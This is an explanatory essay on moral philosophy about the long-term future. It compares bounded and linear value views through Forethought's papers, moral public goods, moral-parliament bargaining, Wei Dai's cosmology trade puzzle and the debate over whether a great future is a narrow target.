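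Two groups with different linear views also gain much less from trade. If each owns half the stars, a deal can at most double what each gets, and only if some hybrid use is nearly perfect by both standards. A society both blissful and wise might suit a hedonist and a lover of wisdom. But Forethought points out that similar values can be harder to combine than dissimilar ones. Two people who value the worship of different gods may find no compromise, while either could strike a deal with an environmentalist.

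Bargaining also lets people make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If people carry out even a small share of such threats across the galaxies, both goods and bads may reach their limits under separate addition, leaving a future worth zero at best. How the galaxies are divided could then change the bounded term as much as a choice about extinction could.

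### A good that everyone values a little

Most people want several kinds of thing, so an owner of galaxies may have both satiable and insatiable wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models such owners. A moral public good, a term from Paul Christiano, is something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it, such as an end to factory farming.

In Forethought's opening example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which only she values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. She values a galaxy of her own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilizations, so if she acts alone, she chooses the copies. If all the owners agree to build civilizations, each gets a million galaxies of civilizations instead of one galaxy of her copies, which is a thousand times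 better by her own standards.

The main model gives each person the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is her spending on basic goods such as food and shelter, and y is her spending on private projects such as copies of herself. Here g is the paper's own symbol for everyone's total spending on the shared good, in dollars. Total wealth is $100 trillion.

We can work out how people spend it by comparing how much utility one more dollar adds in each use. A dollar spent on basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which shrinks as x grows. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹².

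A single ruler who owns everything never buys the shared good, since a private project always adds more. She buys basic goods until 1/(2√x) falls to 0.025, at x = $400, and spends the rest of the $100 trillion on private projects.

If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act alone, each makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on private projects.

If they coordinate, every other person matches each dollar that one person gives to the shared good. Together, these dollars add 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice what a private project adds. Each person then spends money on basic goods only until 1/(2√x) falls to 0.05, at x = 100, and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

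| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. But someone who keeps her own money while everyone else pays gets about 755, so each person is tempted to free-ride.

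The satiable want corresponds to the bounded view here, although √x has no upper limit. It accounts for 1% of spending once people coordinate, and linear wants determine the rest. The timing of a bargain therefore matters too. A person with $300 spends all of it on basic goods, so a modest offer would please her a great deal. If the same person has $10,000 and nobody to coordinate with, she puts 96% into private projects, and no modest offer would satisfy her.

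In the model, linear wants can also compete with each other. Suppose that, on the linear view in the mixture, private projects achieve 1% of the possible good per dollar and the shared good achieves 50%. If we ignore basic goods, coordination raises the linear term from about 0.01 to about 0.5, much like replacing the wasteful civilization with the efficient one. If people instead agree to leave the galaxies as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as worth nothing, coordination lowers the linear term to zero. The linear term therefore depends more on what people agree on than on how strongly they care about it.

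People may not agree on the most widely shared good. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values each unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and each unit of a good shared by all humanity at 0.0001. For each unit she contributes, cooperating with a billion compatriots gives her 10 million units of value, while cooperating with 10 billion people gives her one million.

Forethought prefers widely distributed power under governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. Voluntary contracts look less promising. In one version, people pay only if at least 90% of them sign. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.001% of a dollar spent on their private projects, each signatory would pay $1 and get $900 in value if the contract took effect, but the chance of that is only 0.001%. People might even change their own values to avoid being asked to pay.

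A lone ruler could still have a reason to fund the shared good. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats her choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe or multiverse will choose. Giving a dollar to the shared good is therefore evidence that they will too. If enough of them share her moral values but not her private ones, this can outweigh her preference for private projects, but only if she accepts this way of making decisions.

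### When people want things in other ways

Forethought is very unsure what people will prefer in the distant future, and its conclusions about dividing power depend on those preferences. Suppose utility is √x + √g, where x now covers all private spending and g is spending on a shared good. If 100 people share the world's wealth equally and each acts alone, they spend about 1% of it on the shared good. A ruler who owned everything would spend half, because one person's private spending reaches diminishing returns sooner than private spending spread across 100 people. If the 100 people coordinate, they spend 99% on the shared good.

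In Forethought's other cases, coordination also helps or at least does no harm, but spreading wealth can reduce spending on the shared good even when people coordinate. Suppose each person needs one unit of private goods and gets nothing from more (a strictly bounded want), and the shared good adds so little that even after coordination everyone buys the private unit first. Out of 1,000 units of wealth, a single ruler would spend 999 on the shared good, while 100 people would together spend 900. With cosmic wealth, this difference would hardly matter.

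It matters much more if people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on private and shared goods, whatever the price. In that case, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of power changes the total. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that charities do more good than they expected.

Forethought notes that the same pattern arises if we picture a person as two agents bargaining over a budget, one who cares about private goods and one who cares about shared goods. If both value spending in the same mathematical form, they divide the budget in a fixed ratio. If the first values spending logarithmically and the second linearly, the fraction spent on shared goods rises with wealth.

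### Bargaining inside one person

A person unsure which moral view is right can imagine delegates for each view bargaining over what to do. Bostrom and Ord proposed a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates make deals, then vote, and the person does what they decide. This method doesn't require comparing the views on a common scale. But under it, the linear term might not decide choices about how to use resources, because delegates don't automatically get more votes when their view has more at stake.

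In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise with a rule from the mathematician John Nash. The rule measures each view's gain from a disagreement point, which is what the view gets if there is no deal. It then raises each gain to the power of the person's credence in that view, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the highest product.

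Suppose a person has 90% credence in the bounded view and 10% in the linear view, the two views want different uses for the stars, and both get nothing without a deal. If the bounded delegate gets x star systems, the rule maximizes

(x/(x + 1))^0.9 × (1 − x/10²²)^0.1

The maximum is at x = 3 × 10¹¹, about one and a half times the number of stars in the Milky Way. The linear delegate gets everything else, despite having only a tenth of the credence.

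A different disagreement point changes this. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each view a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it, and Kaczmarek and colleagues develop the same idea. The bounded delegate then starts with nine tenths of the galaxies and can refuse to give them up. If the bounded view gives no value at all to additional star systems beyond the first million, its delegate is indifferent to keeping the rest.

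In a similar case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, George is confident that common-sense morality lets him spend his savings on his dream car, but has some credence in a view that requires him to give them to a malaria charity. The common-sense delegate is indifferent between the two, and the other delegate has nothing to offer in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or may give only the demanding view's share. By the same reasoning, following the linear view about the galaxies would be permissible but not required. Any small concession that the bounded delegate valued, such as slightly better protection against extinction, would be enough to get a deal.

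The bargaining rule works less well for a single choice between two options. In the earlier case, the efficient civilization carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, so the bounded view prefers the wasteful one by a millionth and the linear view prefers the efficient one by 0.49. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point is the worse option on each view, the rule selects a lottery with odds equal to the credences. The person therefore has a 90% chance of choosing the wasteful civilization, however small the difference between the options on the bounded view. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider replacing such a lottery with its most likely result, which would make the wasteful civilization certain.

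Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, because the answer changes if the person considers several choices together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense view, on which the killing matters much more. Each choice comes down to a coin toss if she considers it separately, but if she considers both together, the best deal is to let the two die and fund extinction prevention, because she then follows each view on the choice to which it gives more weight.

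The same kind of deal can make the linear view decisive again in choices about use. Suppose the person must also decide whether to take a precaution that raises value by 0.01 on the bounded view and lowers it by 0.001 on the linear view. If she considers both choices together, and the disagreement point is each view's worst result among the efficient deals, the rule selects the precaution and the efficient civilization at any credence in the bounded view between about 0.2% and 99.99%.

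Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. This works well for Jenny, who can easily choose one of four combinations. But people may face the choice about extinction centuries before anyone chooses how to use the galaxies. If nobody can decide both at once, the linear delegate cannot offer support on the first choice in return for control of the second.

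### Votes sold before anyone knew the size of the universe

Deals that span long periods cause a different problem, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer and writer on decision theory, described in 2014. He imagined two people, Tom and Eve, making a deal when the universe seemed equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a vastly larger number. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future, and Eve is an egoist who does not. Tom agrees to give Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is the smaller one, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Both gain in expectation, Eve because she expects to receive more money than she pays, and Tom because he cares so much more about what he can achieve in the larger universe.

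Delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Delegates who care about vast scale would trade their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Our best cosmology now suggests that we live in a small one, so they would have lost their votes here. Wei Dai found that he still cared about astronomical waste, and asked whether he should stop caring.

*Moral trade impact distributions and large worlds* (2024), a post by the forum writer Larks, extends the argument to trades between moral theories made before anyone knows which people each theory will influence. A theory that mainly requires each person to keep certain rules gives equal weight to influence over each person. A theory that adds up welfare gives the most weight to influence over powerful people. On one assumption about how impact varies, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters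 under the rule-based theory but only 38% of total impact. A trade might therefore have ordinary people follow rules while leaders maximize welfare.

Larks applies the same reasoning to universes. A bargain made before learning any physics might give theories that add up value control of infinite universes in exchange for all their influence in finite ones. If what we can affect turns out to be finite, we should give those theories less influence, though they might keep some, depending on their bargaining power and on how likely an infinite universe seemed. Some ways of setting a common scale have the problem that they weaken the linear view whenever astronomers discover more galaxies. Under this bargain, the linear view instead loses influence when there are too few galaxies.

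The trade need not affect the choice between the wasteful and the efficient civilization. A satisfied bounded delegate has no reason to buy votes on that choice, because it is either indifferent or slightly favours the efficient civilization, as the linear delegate does. It would rather buy votes on extinction, where it has a lot at stake. An egoist like Eve would want votes on how to spend money today. The linear delegate could sell its votes on both of those questions and still decide how to use the galaxies.

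But even a slight preference for the wasteful civilization can change this. Suppose the bounded delegate prefers it by a millionth, as before, and that the reachable universe once seemed equally likely to hold 10²² or 10³⁰ star systems. The bounded delegate could offer to give up half a millionth in the larger universe, which would gain the linear delegate the same fraction of 10³⁰ star systems. That is 5 × 10²³ star systems' worth of good, about a hundred times what the linear delegate loses by accepting the wasteful civilization here. Both would agree to the deal, and the linear view would lose a use choice in which it has nearly everything at stake. The same could happen with bounded views that care about suffering or variety, whose delegates would have much stronger reasons to trade for those votes.

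Some readers took the puzzle as a reason to doubt the parliament. One replied that delegates should make conditional plans that respond to new facts, instead of permanently giving up power. Someone answered that both sides would support a deal that gives up this flexibility if the future turns out to be short. Delegates like Eve want more power soon, and delegates like Tom care more about having it in an open-ended future. Forbidding such trades can lead a person to choose one option even though another is better according to every view she takes seriously.

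Another reply, in the discussion of Plant's proposal, is that deals based on past evidence should not bind a person who now knows better. On this approach, she follows only the deals that her delegates would have made earlier with the evidence she has today. If she is now certain that the universe is small, the linear delegate would not have traded its votes for influence in a large one.

However, it is hard to be certain about cosmology. A one-in-a-million chance that civilization could reach 10³⁰ star systems is worth 10²⁴ systems in expectation, a hundred times as many as we now expect to reach. If that chance remains, the linear delegate would still trade its votes over the future we expect for control over the larger one. To prevent this, the person would have to limit the influence of such small probabilities, which goes against how linear views treat them in every other case.

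## What the cases share, and how narrow the target is

Each row of the table covers one of the seven choices and shows how much each term changes, before weighting, when people take the first option instead of the second. The weights matter if reasonable disagreement about them could change which term determines the choice.

| Choice | Change in bounded term | Change in linear term | Which term governs | Do the weights matter? |
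|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reachable stars used a tenth as well as possible, instead of extinction | almost +1 | +0.1 | Bounded, unless b is over 10 times a | Yes |
| The efficient civilization instead of the wasteful one | +10⁻²⁰ | +0.49 | Linear, unless a is over 5 × 10¹⁹ times b | No |
| Settling space a year earlier instead of later | +2 × 10⁻³¹ | +2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Linear, unless a is over 10²⁰ times b | No |
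| A 70% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, instead of the safe option | −0.07 | +0.65 | Linear if b is above 0.1 | Yes |
| A vast civilization without suffering, instead of one with a single star system's worth (separate addition) | +0.5 | +10⁻²² | Bounded, unless b is over 5 × 10²¹ times a | No |
| A varied civilization instead of endless copies | +0.499 | −0.8 | Bounded if b is below 0.38 | Yes |
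| Keeping every galaxy instead of only the Milky Way, if the other owners would produce nothing of value | +5 × 10⁻¹¹ | +0.1 | Linear, unless a is over 2 billion times b | No |

The distinction between survival choices and use choices explains only part of this pattern, since the choices about suffering and variety are use choices too.

### When the linear term governs a use choice

Suppose every option comes within some small distance d of the ceiling on the bounded view. The bounded term then cannot differ by more than d between any two of them, whatever the shape of the curve. So the linear term governs whenever

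b × (difference in linear term) > a × d

The wasteful civilization falls 10⁻²⁰ short of the ceiling. With b at 0.1, the linear term decides the comparison if it differs by more than 9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is the good of 900 star systems out of a possible 10²². Even under the slow logarithmic function, which leaves the wasteful civilization 0.02 short, the linear term needs to differ by only about 0.19.

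The linear term therefore decides a choice about how to use resources if four conditions hold: the ceiling on the difference our own civilization makes is low, every option comes close to that ceiling, the options don't differ in bads in a way that changes the bounded term, and none of them changes the chance of survival.

A view with a ceiling on value far beyond civilization's reach is linear in practice, but a ceiling can also be too low. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if the world were already close to its maximum value, a long future could add little, so there would be little reason to protect it. A bounded view on which survival matters for the sake of the distant future therefore needs a ceiling well above what Earth has achieved so far, yet within easy reach of a civilization that spreads to other stars.

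The second condition fails in the gamble because common-sense utopia is still some way below the ceiling. It also fails in the case of variety because endless copies are far below the ceiling. The third condition fails under separate addition when the last traces of suffering are at stake, but not when a reform would only halve an enormous amount of suffering.

The condition about survival is less strict when the linear term differs a lot. If the efficient civilization carries an extra risk of extinction before it spreads, it remains better than a guaranteed wasteful one until that risk reaches about 5% with b at 0.1, or almost a third with b at 0.5. But when the linear term differs by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹, as it does for a year's delay, changing the chance of survival by a few parts in a trillion is enough to reverse the decision.

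Few of today's decisions meet all four conditions, since almost any policy important enough to affect how people use the galaxies probably also affects whether they get there. Choices that affect only how resources are used will be more common later, if civilization becomes secure. Until then, the result is most useful for identifying which parts of a decision depend on the weights.

### Fussy and easygoing views

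Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a narrow target by considering all the ways the future could go if civilization survives and people make no more serious effort than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those may be. A moral view is fussy if mostly-great futures (those worth more than 0.5) have a probability below about 1% among them. The more likely such futures are, the more easygoing the view.

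Linear views are fussy by this definition, because an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies empty would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Bounded views that add up goods and bads separately are also fussy, because a future must contain almost no bads to do well on them. Views that add goods and bads together and put a low ceiling on the value of the difference we make are easygoing, but Forethought finds them implausible for the reasons discussed above.

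Even a total utilitarian might not value resources linearly in practice. Forethought considers one who mainly wants to raise the chance of creating an infinite amount of value. A civilization with that goal would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise the chance by less. It could then achieve much of what matters with a small share of the universe. Forethought argues that the target would still be narrow, because hardly any civilization would pursue such an unusual goal without deliberately trying to do what is best.

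Present-day examples support fussiness as well as cosmic numbers do. Forethought notes that the world is already a catastrophe on many moral views. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying from preventable diseases, and environmentalists see the destruction of ecosystems. On each of these views, one serious flaw removes much of the value of a society that many of its members think is decent.

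Greater wealth would not remove every such flaw. If people own digital minds as they own software today, the future may contain a vast injustice. If digital minds instead receive full voting rights, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Forethought argues that neither policy is safe on every reasonable view.

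This matters for bounded views as well as linear ones. The simple model assumes that, on a bounded view, the value of a vast civilization depends only on how much good it produces. If a view also requires justice or freedom throughout, a civilization can span every galaxy without its value reaching saturation. The width of the target then depends on how many surviving futures meet such requirements.

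Forethought also gives a psychological reason to distrust the feeling that a near-perfect future is within reach. People often think that one more improvement would make their lives almost ideal, then adjust to it and want something else. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might also come to see how much better things could be. This is only a weak reason to be careful with the intuition behind low ceilings, because people also stop noticing good health once they get used to it, and their health is still just as valuable.

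### How much of the optimum is enough

To see how the mixture classifies futures, let f be the share of the linear optimum that a future achieves. The wasteful civilization has an f of 0.01 and the efficient one an f of 0.5. If a and b add up to 1 and the bounded term is saturated, a future's value is

a + b·f

A future is mostly-great if this value exceeds 0.5 and a eutopia if it exceeds 0.9. Solving for f, a mostly-great future requires f to exceed (0.5 − a)/(1 − a), and a eutopia requires it to exceed (0.9 − a)/(1 − a).

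The last two columns of the table apply these thresholds to Forethought's toy model, which multiplies five random factors together. In that model, the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a product of about 0.64, so f is a future's product divided by 0.64.

| Weight on the bounded view (a) | f needed for a mostly-great future | f needed for eutopia | Chance of a mostly-great future in the toy model | Chance of eutopia in the toy model |
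|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | any | any | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | any | 0.8 | almost 100% | 0.06% |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 0 (linear view) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

At a = 0.9, every saturated future is both mostly-great and a eutopia, even one that wastes 99% of its resources. Strictly, a future with very few stars falls slightly below 0.9, because its bounded value isn't exactly 1. The linear term makes up the difference at about 3 × 10¹¹ well-run star systems, or one and a half Milky Ways. At a = 0.1, the mixture is almost as demanding as the linear view, and it is fussy by Forethought's 1% standard.

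Between these weights, the chance of a mostly-great future rises abruptly. In the toy model, it is 8% at a = 0.4, 44% at a = 0.49 and practically 100% at a = 0.5. At a = 0.5, the bounded term alone is enough to make the futures count as mostly great, even though the futures themselves are the same. Someone unsure whether a is 0.4 or 0.5 therefore has little reason to rely on claims that mostly-great futures are rare or common.

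The toy model leaves out futures with negative value, which affects every row of the table. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's critique, points out that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative value, although a future that spread wild-animal suffering through the galaxies, or mistreated vast numbers of digital beings, could easily be worse than nothing. Allowing for such futures would lower the chances in the table, especially at high values of a, where the model currently makes success almost automatic.

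The critique also argues that MacAskill understates his conclusion. If value is the product of hundreds of factors, an average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the optimum, and improving the future would be astronomically more important than securing survival. In the toy model, 67 factors are enough to bring the average product that low. On the linear view, with an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the future would then gain about 4 × 10²⁰ times as much as securing survival.

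In the mixture, the bounded term removes this ratio. With b at 0.1, securing survival gains 0.18 and perfecting the future gains 0.08, however close to zero f is. On the linear view, the same assumption also makes partial progress nearly worthless in absolute terms, since doubling one factor only raises 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

### Measured from extinction, or among surviving futures

If a is 0.9, a future that achieves 1% of the linear optimum is worth 0.901, which makes it a eutopia on a scale that starts at extinction. But if survival is secure and people compare only saturated futures, the scale runs from about 0.9 for the worst to 1 for the best. The same future is then only 1% of the way up the scale, because it gains 0.001 out of a possible 0.1.

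For any b above zero, (a + b·f − a)/b = f, so a cancels. Among saturated futures, the mixture therefore ranks outcomes exactly as the linear view does, and a future gets halfway to the best only if it achieves half the linear optimum.

Both figures can be right because they describe different gambles. The 0.901 means the future is as good as a 90.1% chance of the best feasible future and a 9.9% chance of extinction. The 1% means it is as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of a barely saturated one. Moving the zero of the scale changes only what "most" refers to in the claim that a future has achieved most of the possible value, not how the mixture ranks any two options.

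A low score on either scale can make a future sound barren. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in talk of fractions. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever had. He also described a view on which people are content if their own part of the universe goes well and the rest avoids anything repugnant. He thought this view was less tenable than it first appears, but "not totally doomed".

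How hard it is to reach the remaining value depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the likely ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether the best uses produce more than a thousand times as much value as the other uses people are likely to choose. The reports of ecstasy suggest a fat tail, but the paper also cites the Weber–Fechner law, which suggests a thin one. According to this law, sensations of brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too.

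However, the law may hold within one kind of experience but fail between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream. The paper adds that there was stronger selection for intense pain than for intense joy, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can rarely gain as much so quickly. Other minds might therefore be capable of far greater joys than ours. We can infer little from this evidence about beings nobody has yet designed, so it is plausible but far from established that most of the remaining value is hard to reach.

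### Which decisions need which scale

*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a way to separate the two scales within a single decision. It divides the value of an action into an existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid it. For saturated futures in the mixture, the division is

value of action = (change in chance of survival) × (a + b·f) + (new chance of survival) × b × (change in f)

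where the f in the first product is its level without the action. The weight a appears only in that product. People who are deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics therefore need the scale that starts at extinction. People who are deciding how to govern galaxies that civilization will reach anyway need only f. A decision that affects both needs the whole formula.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and f is 0.1. On the linear view, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as raising f to about 0.101. With b at 0.5, it is worth as much as raising f to 0.114, and with b at 0.1, as much as raising f to 0.21.

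Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which depends only on the first product. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule would be justified if all likely futures were either nearly worthless or nearly the best. A mixture with a at 0.9 comes close to this, since extinction has value 0 and every saturated future has a value between 0.9 and 1. But the rule still can't guide a choice between options with the same chance of survival, because it ranks them equally.

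A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less useful than other rules. The commenter also proposed a weaker version of the all-or-nothing picture, in which most lasting changes that move civilization away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. Such changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following the rule.

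Whether permanently bad institutions count as a catastrophe depends on where the scale starts. If they lower f from 0.5 to 0.04, the future loses 92% of its value on the linear view. In the mixture with a at 0.9, its value falls from 0.95 to 0.904, a loss of about 5%. Someone who judges catastrophes only by the second scale would overlook a change that matters enormously once survival is secure.

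### Whether the stakes are equal

The thresholds for f would be easy to apply if a were a person's credence in the bounded view, but a equals that credence only if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the assumption of equal gaps "entirely arbitrary", since the shared 0 and 1 are only notation. They also object that it would weaken the linear view whenever astronomers found more galaxies within reach.

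If the gap is k times as large on the linear view, someone with credence p in the bounded view has

a = p/(p + (1 − p)k)

For a person who is 90% confident that value is bounded, a is 0.9 when k is 1, 0.5 when k is 9, and 0.1 when k is 81. In Forethought's worked example, comparing the views in pairs gives a k of 10,000. This puts a below 0.001, so the thresholds for f are almost the same as on the linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the fairest ways of combining bounded and unbounded views are fussy.

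A sceptic can accept that equal stakes are arbitrary and still reject a large k. One argument for doing so, which Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a footnote, appeals to a bargain in which linear views trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones. In *moral trade impact distributions and large worlds*, Larks considers whether this is unfair to linear views and answers that they have the most to gain from the trade. But Larks also allows that infinite worlds may be impossible, or that views on which value grows faster than linearly might outbid linear views for the largest worlds. In either case, linear views would have less reason to give up influence here.

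*Beyond Existential Risk* itself gives the sceptic another reply. Suppose someone thinks the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as a typical one, but gives some credence to views on which it is a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good. If the first view gets 90% credence and each later view gets a tenth as much as the one before, the four views contribute 9, 90, 900 and 9 million to the expected value of the best use. The most extreme view dominates, and someone can always propose a more extreme one.

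The paper compares this to the St Petersburg game, a gamble whose average payoff is infinite, and takes it as a sign that such scales give too much weight to views with extreme upside. A sceptic can make the same objection to a scale on which the linear view has 10,000 times as much at stake.

This reply is a good reason to distrust very large values of k, but it doesn't support k = 1. A sceptic could keep the large k and lower their credence in the linear view, on the grounds that its verdicts about gambles are unbelievable. But with k at 10,000, that credence would have to fall below about one in 10,000 before a reached 0.5. Being that confident that the linear view is false seems hard to defend in a field where every view has serious problems.

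The width of the target measured from extinction is therefore unsettled, since reasonable scales give almost any value of a. The dispute does not affect how the mixture ranks saturated futures, because changing k changes b, which multiplies every difference between those futures equally.

If there is no limit to how bad suffering can make a future, even a small chance of a terrible one can make extinction look preferable. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that if common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit on value, survival is bad in expectation when the chance that civilization fills the universe with suffering is more than about one in 10²². This could be so even if the target were wide enough that almost every future counted as a eutopia.

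### A narrow target is not an unlikely one

A fussy view implies that mostly-great futures are rare when nobody seriously tries to bring them about, but not that they are unlikely overall. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought compares them with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same point about cars, which are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, though General Motors is very likely to produce them.

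Forethought compares the search for a great future to an expedition to a small island. The ship might steer well, meaning that most powerful people discover what is best and want to bring it about. Or a few people in smaller boats might find the island and the others benefit, meaning that only some people discover what is best and want to bring it about, and they then trade with the rest. Forethought considers the second route more likely.

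It gives several reasons for doubting that most people will converge. Today's agreement on health, wealth and freedom partly reflects their usefulness for almost any purpose, and it may disappear once people can pursue their final goals directly. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress often came from oppressed groups demanding change, which is impossible for chickens, for people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them, and for digital minds designed never to complain.

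Advanced AI could help people notice factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, but Forethought doubts that this would remove disagreement between people who start from different values or trust different methods of reflection. Some people might not want to act on the results of their reflection.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade moved his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. If we read this as a range for f, a surviving future is worth 0.905 to 0.91 in the mixture when b is 0.1, and 0.145 to 0.19 when b is 0.9.

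The estimate is an average, not the probability of hitting the target. An average of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance that civilization uses everything perfectly and otherwise achieves nothing. It could also mean that people who use resources perfectly are certain to control a tenth of the galaxies and the rest are wasted. On the linear view, the two prospects are equally good, but only the first offers any chance of a mostly-great future.

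The second prospect is closer to what several people expect. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may well divide space between them. The future's value would then fall somewhere between the extremes, and people could improve it by slightly increasing the share that goes to those with better values. One reader of *Against Maxipok* expected most of the variation in value to come from whether humanity reflects thoroughly and what share of its resources it then uses according to its conclusions. Another pointed out that if thousands of independent groups divide space, their successes and failures will average out, and the total will be hard to influence after the division.

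In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader who accepted that the target is narrow asked why anyone should aim at it when Forethought itself thinks society will probably miss. The reader suggested working instead to make society improve reliably and reach a very good future, even if it never reaches the best one.

For the linear term, this disagreement is smaller than it seems. Crossing the threshold to mostly-great adds no extra value, and raising f from 0.1 to 0.2 adds exactly as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. Better institutions that reliably double a low f are therefore worth as much as a small chance of perfection with the same average f. The two strategies conflict only if settling for a very good future prevents a much better one later, as it might if people made the settlement permanent.
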